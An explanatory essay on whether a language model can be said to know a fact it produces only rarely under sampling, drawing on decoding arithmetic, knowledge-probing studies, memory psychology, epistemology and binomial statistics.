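# Does a language model know a fact it can only rarely produce?

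## How a model answers, and why a right answer can be rare

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and this training adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that its predictions depend on. After training, the model can answer many factual questions without a search engine or documents. Researchers call questions asked this way "closed-book" because the model has to answer them from its parameters alone.

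A model may give different answers when asked the same closed-book question repeatedly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of such questions 128 times each. Sometimes the right answer appears only once in 128 attempts, which leaves open whether the model knows the fact. The fact may be in the model's parameters but hard to retrieve, or the parameters may hold nothing on the matter and the model may have guessed correctly. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt or a little more training might bring out a fact already in the parameters, whereas a missing fact has to come from another source.

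### From probabilities to an answer

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added to the text, the network runs again, and "Darwin" should be likely.

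The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A single unlikely token can make an answer rare. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, the probability of the whole name is their product, about 0.8%. The same answer can also be worded in different ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Each wording has its own probability, and the chance of a right answer is the sum over all the acceptable wordings. Since nobody can easily list them all, researchers often draw many answers and have a second language model, called a judge model, mark each one as correct or incorrect.

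Softmax also never returns exactly zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string. The right answer to any question therefore has some probability under any model. A nonzero probability is no sign that the model knows the answer, though the size of that probability might be.

A separate procedure, the decoder, uses the model's probabilities to choose each token of the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this produces the same output every time if the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment stay the same.

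A single greedy output doesn't show how probable the right answer was. A model that gives a wrong answer a 41% probability and the right one 40% outputs the wrong one. So does a model that gives them 62% and 0.8%, and so does one that gives the right answer a one-in-a-billion chance. Yet most evaluations judged models on a single output per question when *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) examined the practice, largely because running a model many times and marking the results costs money.

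Greedy decoding can also miss the answer that the model makes most probable. Suppose "Red" is the most likely first token of a name, at 40%, but its most likely continuation has a probability of only 50%. The best answer that begins with "Red" then has a probability of 20%. "Blue" has a probability of 35%, but "Heron" follows it 90% of the time, so "Blue Heron" has a probability of 31.5%. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "Red" as the first token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the same point about passages from books. The loss is small for short factual answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three models, and picking the most probable one gave 22.3% accuracy on average, against 21.2% for greedy decoding.

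The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. The network sets the lengths of the segments, but the throw itself uses no information about language.

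In each of the 128 attempts, the model computes the same probabilities at the start of its answer. The one right answer came up because a random draw happened to select an unlikely answer, not because the model recalled the fact better that time. Taken together, the attempts measure how likely the right answer is. Its accessibility is how often it appears under one fixed prompt and one fixed setting. The many answers that appear only rarely make up the low-probability tail.

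### An obscure record label

In an invented example, someone asks a model which label released the only album by a little-known folk trio. The right answer is Larkfield, a label that put out a handful of records. (Gekhman and colleagues chose record labels as one of their four kinds of test fact because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark.) To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each label's name is a single token and ignore all but five answers. The model assigns a probability of 62% to Columbia, 21% to Decca, 9% to Atlantic and 7.2% to Verve, all of which are wrong, and 0.8% to Larkfield.

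The model answers Columbia every time under greedy decoding. When sampled, it gives the right answer, Larkfield, once in 125 attempts on average, so 128 attempts should include it about once.

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the patterns of the training text, so a high probability means, as Aboulalaâ puts it, "typical, not correct". Columbia and Decca have released many albums, so a model with no information about this trio would still do well to favour them. The 0.8% on Larkfield could be the weak effect of a training sentence about the trio, or it could be the share that this model gives Larkfield whenever a question concerns an obscure folk act, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

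It is also less fixed than it looks. Before drawing a token, most systems apply a temperature, *T*. They divide the scores by *T*, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling so that the results again add up to one:

new probability of answer *i* = p_i^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all answers *j*)

At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so Larkfield's 0.008 becomes 0.000064. Dividing that by the sum of the five squares, 0.4418, gives 0.000145, or about 1 in 6,900. At temperature 2, the exponent is one half, so 0.008 becomes its square root, 0.0894. Dividing that by the sum of the five roots, 1.903, gives 4.7%, or about 1 in 21.

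| Answer | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (wrong) | 87.0% | 62% | 41.4% |
| Decca (wrong) | 10.0% | 21% | 24.1% |
| Atlantic (wrong) | 1.8% | 9% | 15.8% |
| Verve (wrong) | 1.2% | 7.2% | 14.1% |
| Larkfield (right) | 0.014% | 0.8% | 4.7% |

At temperature 2 a run of 128 attempts would contain six right answers on average. At temperature 0.5 one would need about 54 such runs to expect a single one. The parameters are identical throughout, and whatever the model knows about the trio, it knows equally at all three temperatures. So "1 in 128" describes a model together with a setting. What temperature cannot do is change the order. Columbia stays on top and Larkfield at the bottom, however far one turns the dial. (With names of several tokens the arithmetic gets messier, because the rescaling happens afresh at each token.)

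Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, often 90% or 95%. At temperature 1, a 95% threshold keeps the four wrong labels and removes Larkfield. Its accessibility is then exactly zero, so no number of attempts would produce it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly released models, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 95%, according to Aboulalaâ. Those settings would also remove Larkfield. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also set temperature to 1 by default for programmers, but several leading models can now be used only at that value, so an outsider cannot always repeat a count at a different temperature.

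Engineers have a good reason to cut off the tail. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as full of odd tokens that are each very unlikely but together probable enough to spoil a text quite often. If the tail is mostly such tokens, anyone who hopes to find knowledge there needs a way to tell it apart from them.

Real distributions can be as lopsided as the invented one. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. "BMW" had a probability of 76.1%, while "Volvo", which counted as correct, had 1.2%. "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, had a probability near zero and did not appear in 1,000 samples. The 1.2% is hard to interpret, because the question contains the word "Volvo" and the model could have copied it.

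### Stored and reachable in human memory

The word "accessibility" has an older use in psychology. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information "available" if a person's memory holds it and "accessible" if the person can recall it under given conditions. To separate the two, they played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. The students heard a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Afterwards, half the students received answer sheets listing the category names, and the other half received sheets with only blank numbered lines.

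Both halves had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so their memories should have held the same amount when the test began. But the students with the category names recalled more. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, they recalled about 35 words and the others about 16, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%. On the easiest list, 12 words in groups of four, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

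A student who reads "weapons" can guess "bomb" without remembering anything, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing could have helped on the list with the smallest reliable gap between students with and without cues. Those with cues wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, of which 1.7 were correct. Based on published figures for which words people think of first for a category, blind guessing would have made 0.16 of those extra words correct.

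They concluded that what is accessible in memory does not reveal all that is available. Many, though not necessarily all, of the words that the uncued students failed to write down were still in memory. Even with cues, students missed about 13 of the 48 words, and the experiment did not show whether those had faded or only needed a stronger hint.

Recall also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) cites a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half the words were recalled all three times.

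The best-known case of a memory that is present but out of reach is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but feels sure of knowing it and expects to recall it at any moment. In a 1966 laboratory study, *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill read definitions of rare words, such as "sextant" and "sampan", to 56 students and asked anyone in the state to write down whatever they could about the missing word. The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student either recalled the word or recognised it when the experimenter read it out, and in 57% of those cases the student had guessed its first letter correctly. Brown and McNeill required later recall, or recognition without further teaching, as proof that a student knew the word, rather than relying on the feeling alone.

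Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, point out that the 1966 study collected no first letters from students who could not recall a word and did not have the feeling, so it had nothing to compare the 57% with. They cite a 2023 experiment that measured correct guesses as a share of all guesses offered. People in the state guessed more often than people outside it, but their guesses were no more likely to be correct. The feeling does predict whether someone will later pick out the right word from a set of options, but it doesn't guarantee that the word is in memory.

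Gekhman and colleagues mention the tip-of-the-tongue state only to ask whether models might show a similar gap, which they then test on models directly. The direct test is needed because the psychology is an analogy, not evidence about what a language model stores, though it does supply a useful distinction and some good experimental habits, such as checking for guesses. A person's memory changes from one attempt to the next, while a model given the same prompt again starts from the same parameters and the same probabilities. The experimenters in Toronto had also played every word to the students minutes before the test, whereas someone who gets "Larkfield" once in 128 attempts usually doesn't know whether the model's training data ever mentioned the trio.

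## What researchers count as knowing a fact

Researchers who count the facts a language model knows define knowing a fact in different ways. Some look only at the model's most probable answer. Others reword the question, draw several samples, or check how the right answer ranks against wrong ones. The model that gives Larkfield a probability of 0.8% knows the trio's label under some of these definitions but not under others. For several of them, that probability alone isn't enough to tell whether the model knows the label.

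### One correct completion

An early and influential definition came from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and turned it into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model knew the fact if it could fill the gap. Their strongest model was the larger version of BERT, a Google system trained to restore missing words. They ranked about 21,000 single-token candidates by probability and looked for the right one near the top:

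precision at *k* = 1 if the right answer is among the top *k* candidates, otherwise 0

If a model counts as knowing a fact only when it ranks the right answer first (*k* = 1), BERT knew 32% of some 34,000 facts from the Wikidata database. The right answer was in its top ten for around 60% of the facts and in its top 100 for 80%. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) includes the cut-off when it describes what a model knows, so a model "knows" a fact "@3" if the right answer is in its top three.

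In one of the 2019 examples, BERT had to complete a sentence about the record label that represented Joe Cocker. The right answer, Capitol, came fourth with a probability of about 4%, behind EMI (about 7%), BMG and Universal. BERT therefore knew Cocker's label @4 but not @3. In the invented example, Larkfield comes fifth, so the model knows the trio's label @5, but this shows little because there are only five labels to choose from.

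Petroni and colleagues regarded their figures as a lower bound, because the model might have produced other facts if they had worded their sentences differently. But the figures can also be too high, since a system that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have got 22% of the same facts right without any information about the subjects.

### The same answer in different words

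If a model names one broadcaster for "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and another for "*Homeland* originally aired on ___", it is odd to credit it with knowing where the series was shown. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations and measured how often a model's answer survived the change of wording:

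consistency = pairs of wordings that get the same answer ÷ all pairs of wordings

A fact with *n* wordings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of wordings. Suppose the question about the trio has eight wordings, and the model's top answer is Columbia for seven of them and Larkfield for one. Then 21 of the 28 pairs agree, all on the wrong label, and consistency is 75%. The measure covers only agreement, and Elazar and colleagues treat correctness separately. Their baseline, which always gives the most common answer, is perfectly consistent and 23% accurate.

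They combined the two in a stricter score, which credits a model with a fact only if it answers correctly in every wording. The larger BERT did this for 29.5% of the facts, and it answered correctly in at least one wording for 65.7%. So, based on the same answers, the model counts as knowing roughly two-thirds of the facts by the generous standard but fewer than a third by the strict one. In the eight-wording example, the model knows about Larkfield only by the generous standard.

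Elazar and colleagues used the generous figure to estimate how much of the required knowledge the models "have", and took the remaining failures as evidence that a large part of it was not stored. That conclusion is reasonable, given nearly nine wordings per relation on average. The successes are weaker evidence that a fact was stored, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to be right by luck, and the experiment made this more likely by limiting the models to answers that fitted the relation.

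### Four categories from 170 answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) created a separate category for facts a model only rarely gets right. They were studying what happens when developers train a model on facts it doesn't already know, so they first had to sort the facts. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they took one greedy answer and sampled 16 more at temperature 0.5, giving ten greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

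In the table, G is the share of greedy answers that were correct and S is the share of sampled answers that were correct.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | G between 0 and 1 | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0, S above 0 | 17% |
| Unknown | G = 0, S = 0 | 36% |

A fact is WeaklyKnown if the model never gets it right under greedy decoding but gets it right in at least one sampled answer. Gekhman and colleagues count such facts as known because, they argue, a model that sometimes gives the right answer "must have some association with the relevant fact".

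A model can sometimes produce the right answer without knowing the fact. One of the paper's own examples of a WeaklyKnown fact is the occupation of a man named Scott McGrew. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the samples included "musician" and the right answer, "journalist". A model that had never encountered McGrew could produce "journalist" by guessing common occupations.

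The researchers checked the categories by training the model further on one set of questions and testing it on others, so that any right answer had to draw on what the model already had. When they trained it on a natural mix of the categories and stopped at peak performance, the model correctly answered 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. Accuracy on Unknown facts stayed at or below 3.2% whichever category they trained on. This is good evidence that a little training can bring out few of the facts labelled Unknown. Using ten sets of examples to label the facts made the Unknown category more reliable, because with fewer sets the model could answer questions in that category more often.

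The evidence about WeaklyKnown facts is harder to interpret. Their accuracy of 14.1% is well above 1.8%, so the category is informative. But questions with guessable answers are more likely to get a lucky correct answer both in the 160 samples and in the later test, so guessing alone could put the two categories in this order.

The border between Unknown and WeaklyKnown depends heavily on the settings, as the Larkfield example shows. By definition, a fact is Unknown only if the model has zero chance of giving the right answer, which softmax never allows. In practice, "Unknown" means that the model gave no right answer in 170 attempts. At temperature 0.5, Larkfield's probability falls to about 1 in 6,900. If that held for all ten sets of examples, the 160 samples would include Larkfield only about 2% of the time, so the fact would almost certainly be Unknown. At temperature 1, the same number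 of samples would include it about 72% of the time, which would make the fact WeaklyKnown.

Later researchers have kept the scheme but changed the boundaries between its categories. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used 20 prompts, and only 5.3% of its facts were WeaklyKnown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses only three categories and classifies a fact as MaybeKnown if a model gets it right sometimes but not always.

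### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues took a different approach in *Inside-Out*, their 2025 study. Because a single output depends on the decoder and the wording, they looked instead at whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Their definition needs a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. It then pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

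K for one question = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K for the fact = the average over all phrasings of the question

K* = 1 if K for the fact is exactly 1, otherwise 0

K* stands for perfect knowledge, in which every right answer beats every wrong one in every phrasing. (In the experiments they used one phrasing per question, to save computation.)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to the answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The score can also be internal, coming from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with an internal score than with any output-based score, by a margin too large to be chance.

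The record-label example has one right answer, Larkfield, and four wrong ones, which makes four pairs. If the score is the output probability, Larkfield scores lower than the wrong answer in every pair, so K and K* are both 0. A probe might rank Larkfield anywhere, and we can't tell where from its output probability of 0.8%.

K depends heavily on the choice of wrong answers. Adding 996 more labels, all with a lower probability than Larkfield, raises K from 0 to 0.996, although the model has not changed. K* stays at 0 because Columbia still ranks above Larkfield. To avoid inflating K in this way, Gekhman and colleagues took most of their candidates from the model's own greedy and sampled answers. They had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of the questions because the model had not produced it.

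K can also be high when sampling rarely produces the right answer. Suppose that Larkfield still has a probability of 0.8%, but 198 wrong labels share the rest equally, at about 0.5% each. Larkfield is now more likely than any wrong label, so K and K* are both 1 and greedy decoding returns it every time. Sampling at temperature 1 still produces it only about once in 125 attempts. One right answer in 128 may therefore come from a model that ranks the right answer last or from one that ranks it first, and the other 127 answers help to distinguish the two. If 79 of them are "Columbia", the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one. If they are scattered over a hundred labels, Larkfield may still be the model's most likely answer.

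### Encoded in one context, known in all of them

The most elaborate rule keeps storage and recall apart. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to every question at temperature 1. A judge model marked them, and each question *q* got a grade:

g(*q*) = correct responses ÷ (correct + incorrect responses)

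They then used the grade in two rules:

The model encodes the fact if g(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one primed question.

The model knows the fact if g(*q*) > 0.5 for every ordinary question.

A primed question includes the original text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words that stop just before the answer. The model either continues the passage or answers a question placed at its end. The four ordinary questions come without the passage. Two ask for the object of the fact in different phrasings, and two ask for its subject, also in different phrasings. For the folk trio, the model would have to name the label when given the trio and the trio when given the label.

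Calderon and colleagues chose "at least one" for encoding because a single context that elicits the fact shows that the model holds it. They chose "every" for knowing because robust recall shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. They also ran the ordinary questions with "thinking", in which the model produces intermediate text before it answers. The encoding test excludes thinking because it might let a model work out an answer it had never stored. A model may therefore recall an encoded fact directly, recall it only with thinking, or fail to recall it even with thinking.

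Both this encoding rule and the WeaklyKnown category require success on only some attempts, but encoding requires far more. One correct answer in 160 samples makes a fact WeaklyKnown, whereas encoding requires a majority of the responses to a single question to be correct, which means five if all eight are gradable. A model that gives Larkfield a probability of 0.8% would produce it at least five times in about two of every billion sets of eight responses. The drawback of the higher standard is that the passage itself may reveal the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that a reader could not guess from the preceding text.

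| Rule | Does the model know the trio's label? |
|---|---|
| Right answer ranks first | No |
| Right answer ranks in the top five | Yes |
| Right in every wording | No |
| Right in at least one wording | Depends on the other wordings |
| Four categories, samples at temperature 0.5 | Almost certainly Unknown |
| Four categories, samples at temperature 1 | Probably WeaklyKnown |
| K and K*, scored by output probability | No, both are 0 |
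| K and K*, scored by a probe | Depends on the internal states |
| Over half right on every ordinary question | No |
| Over half right on some primed question (encoded) | Depends on the response to the passage |

### Five definitions from philosophy

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues say in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that researchers have mostly picked such rules by intuition. For a firmer basis, they adapted five definitions from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, to language models. They then asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, *p* is a statement such as "Larkfield released the album". "Agree" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

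| Definition | A model knows *p* if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and all that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and has a justification | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* only because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
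| Correct prediction | as for true belief, but only probably, and only for relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |

They count a model as believing *p* when it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives. They tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so the model fails the true-belief test. It passes the justification test because it could explain correctly why platypuses count as mammals. It also passes the correct-prediction test, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

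The 105 respondents were also divided on whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 11% thought so and 54% disagreed; among computer scientists, 34% thought so and 31% disagreed. More of both groups accepted that a language model could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The questionnaire left out the condition about what follows from a belief, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that this put some philosophers off the true-belief definition, so the ratings of the definitions warrant some caution.

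The differences between the first four definitions hardly matter for the record label, because all four require belief. A model that gives Larkfield 0.8% and Columbia 62% does not believe the label is Larkfield, and if it believes anything here, it believes the label is Columbia. The remaining definition relies on a "knowledge bank", and nobody has found such a component in an ordinary language model. On the crudest reading, a model knows whatever it outputs, so it would know that the label is Larkfield in one attempt and Columbia in 79 others. Fierro and colleagues advise against using that definition.

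### The examinee who thought he was guessing

Anyone who says the model still knows the label has to accept that knowledge is possible without belief. Most philosophers reject that idea. The best-known argument for it is a story Colin Radford published in 1966, retold in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2010). A student named Jean is quite certain that he knows no English history. When asked for some dates, he feels that he is guessing, but he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date but did not believe it.

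David Armstrong answered that the case was too unclear to test a theory against, and Radford replied that it might be clear. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel later tried a version of it on passers-by on a Wisconsin campus. In their version, a student named Kate has studied the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before the exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Of thirty people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of another thirty said that she believed it.

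Rose and Schaffer (2012) argue in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that the result comes from an ambiguity in "believe". On their view, Kate has no conscious belief about the date, but she has the information in her mind, and that is the kind of belief knowledge requires. Panic masks the belief without removing it, just as packing can stop a glass from breaking when struck but leaves it fragile. When they repeated the surveys with questions that brought out this sense of "believe", the answers fit the traditional view.

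Everyone in this dispute accepts that Kate learned the date, that a trace of it remained, and that the trace led her to write "1603". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explicitly assume this. Rose and Schaffer add that if the information had not been in Kate's mind after all, nobody could say that she knew, and they quote Radford's remark that such answers come "not by fluke". The story stipulates all this, but in the case of Larkfield we would have to find out whether the same is true of a language model's right answer. Kate's story therefore supports, at most, calling a rare right answer knowledge once someone has shown that it came from a trace of the fact.

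Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also offer a theory, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, of how someone can know a fact without believing it. In this theory, knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency. A juggler may have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. A model could likewise have the capacity to give a correct answer without the tendency to give it. But occasional success doesn't establish a capacity, because the success must be linked to skill. A novice at darts sometimes hits the bullseye, and no one credits the novice with the capacity to do so.

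One way to look for such a link is to check for a pattern across similar questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a model's capability as its consistent behaviour over a group of similar test items. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from a single failed item, since the cause may be unstable generation or an ambiguous question. The same caution applies to a single success. But this definition works better for kinds of question than for individual facts, because a model could do badly on the labels of obscure folk acts in general and still have learned this one.

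### Between believing and not believing

The question may not have a yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, argues that people are often in a state that neither "believes" nor "fails to believe" describes quite accurately. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, reports one of his examples, the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. At the time, Schwitzgebel fully believed that Konstantin had that surname. At eighty, he will have forgotten Konstantin altogether. For years in between, he will recall the name in some situations and not in others, and it would be strange to pick one moment at which the belief disappeared.

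This rests on a view of belief as a cluster of dispositions. In a later blog post, *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel describes believing something as being disposed, to an appropriate degree, to act and react like a stereotypical believer, both inwardly and outwardly. Someone who believes that Larkfield released the album would name it when asked, but would also object to "Columbia", pick Larkfield from a list, and expect to find the trio in Larkfield's catalogue. The 0.8% measures only how often the model does the first of these. If it did all the rest reliably, it would be a good example of an in-between case, but there would be little reason to call it one if it did none of them.

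Rowbottom is not persuaded that any special state is needed. The memory of Konstantin's surname might stay intact while access to it comes and goes, and what Schwitzgebel describes might be an ordinary degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. Language models suit this objection rather well because they assign a probability to every answer in every context, and given those probabilities, the label "in-between" does not help predict anything more.

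The two philosophers also differ over where to look for belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) calls Schwitzgebel's account "superficial", a word he uses himself without meaning it as an insult, because it identifies belief with a surface pattern. "Deep" accounts identify belief with whatever causes the pattern. Most of the definitions for language models are superficial in this sense, and K scored by a probe comes closest to a deep one. The encoding rule of Calderon and colleagues is a hybrid because it infers what a model stores from behaviour alone.

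### Disputes about the word and disputes about the model

More data would not settle some of these disagreements. Whether BERT knows 65.7% of the facts or 29.5% depends on how one scores the same answers. Similarly, a model might always name the label when given the trio but never name the trio when given the label. Petroni and colleagues would say it knows the fact, provided the sentence asks for the label, and Calderon and colleagues would say it doesn't, even though both groups would expect the same answers from it.

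Other disagreements are about what a model will do next. Two models could have identical probabilities for the trio's label, but model A gives Larkfield 0.8% because of a training sentence about the trio, while model B gives Larkfield 0.8% for every obscure folk act. Any definition that uses only their answers to this question must treat them alike.

Other questions could distinguish model A from model B. If asked about another little-known trio, model B would still give Larkfield a probability of 0.8%, whereas model A would probably give it less. Given an article about the original trio that breaks off just before the label's name, model A might complete it correctly more than half the time, while model B could use only the clues in the article. A probe might also find a difference in their internal states. So the claim that a model encodes the fact can turn out to be false, unlike the bare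 claim that it "knows" the fact.

The trace in model A might still be too faint to pass the encoding test. Whether to call the fact encoded would then again be a dispute about a word, but the two models would still differ. The category that most researchers would use for a rare right answer hides this difference, because both models could fall into WeaklyKnown even though the name fits only model A.

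## What one correct answer in 128 samples shows

If a researcher draws 128 answers and "Larkfield" appears once, statistics can be used to estimate the model's probability of giving that answer. Showing that the parameters hold a trace of the fact also requires comparing that probability with the chance of producing "Larkfield" by guessing, which many studies don't do.

### From a count to a rate

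When the prompt and settings stay fixed, each sample is an independent draw with the same chance *p* of being right. The number of hits in *n* samples then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*c* hits) = C(*n*, *c*) × *p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*)

Here C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* of *n* samples. If Larkfield's probability is 0.8%, then 36% of 128-sample runs contain no correct answer, 37% contain exactly one, and 27% contain two or more. Three researchers could run the same test on the same model and report zero, one and three correct answers without making a mistake.

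One correct answer in 128 samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.02% to 4.3%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. Only 2.5% of 128-sample runs would contain any correct answers if the true rate were at the lower end, and only 2.5% would contain one or none if it were at the upper end. Even if the true rate is exactly 1 in 128, a second run has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer.

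A run of 128 samples with no correct answers doesn't show that the model's rate of correct answers is zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is about 2.3%, the rate at which 128 misses in a row would have a 5% chance. If the true rate is 1%, 28% of runs will contain no correct answers.

More samples narrow the interval slowly. Estimating a rate of 0.8% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 7,600 samples. If the model's weights are public, calculating the probability of each acceptable wording directly takes less computation. Small runs are enough for other purposes, such as estimating the share of facts a model gets right more than half the time. Eight responses per question were enough for Calderon and colleagues to estimate that share to within about half a percentage point. But eight samples would include Larkfield only 6% of the time.

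### How one hit becomes 50%

Researchers often report repeated sampling as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. The usual way of estimating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew *n* samples per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

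The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. When only one of the *n* samples is correct, the formula reduces to *k*/*n*, so one correct answer in 128 gives a pass@1 of 0.8%, a pass@64 of 50% and a pass@128 of 100%.

Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* instead gives 39.5% for *k* = 64, but Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average because the curve flattens as *p* rises, so a count that is too low reduces the estimate by more than a count that is too high by the same amount increases it. Their formula is right on average over many runs, but it can still be imprecise for a single question. The interval of 0.02% to 4.3% for the true rate corresponds to a pass@64 between 1% and 94%.

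Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and a version with further training solved 77.5% with 100 samples each. These results are impressive because a program that passes several tests rarely does so by luck, and a programmer can run the tests and keep the program that works. A short factual answer is more likely to be right by luck, and someone who doesn't already know the trio's label can't pick "Larkfield" out of the 128 answers.

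The frequencies themselves help little with that. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several models each question 100 times and looked at the most frequent answer. The more often a model gave that answer, the more likely it was to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, the answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. The researchers did not examine the rarer answers. If the match also held for those, an answer with a probability of 1 in 128 would be correct about once in 128 times.

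Pass@k also depends on the temperature. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples are more likely to include a correct answer. Pass@k also ignores what the wrong answers were. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, uses the same estimator and notes that it ignores how probability is spread over the responses.

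### Hits without knowledge

Suppose a question asks for the year in which a minor politician was born, and the model has nothing on the politician except a rough idea of the period. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 50 plausible years, each attempt has a 2% chance of being right. The chance of at least one hit in 128 attempts is:

1 − (49/50)^128 ≈ 92%

On average, such a model gets the year right 2.56 times per run. A single hit is fewer than guessing alone would supply.

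Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real example of this kind of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that guessed evenly among 365 days would have about a 30% chance of giving the right one at least once in 128 attempts. If it also had to guess the year from 50 possibilities, the chance would fall to 0.7%.

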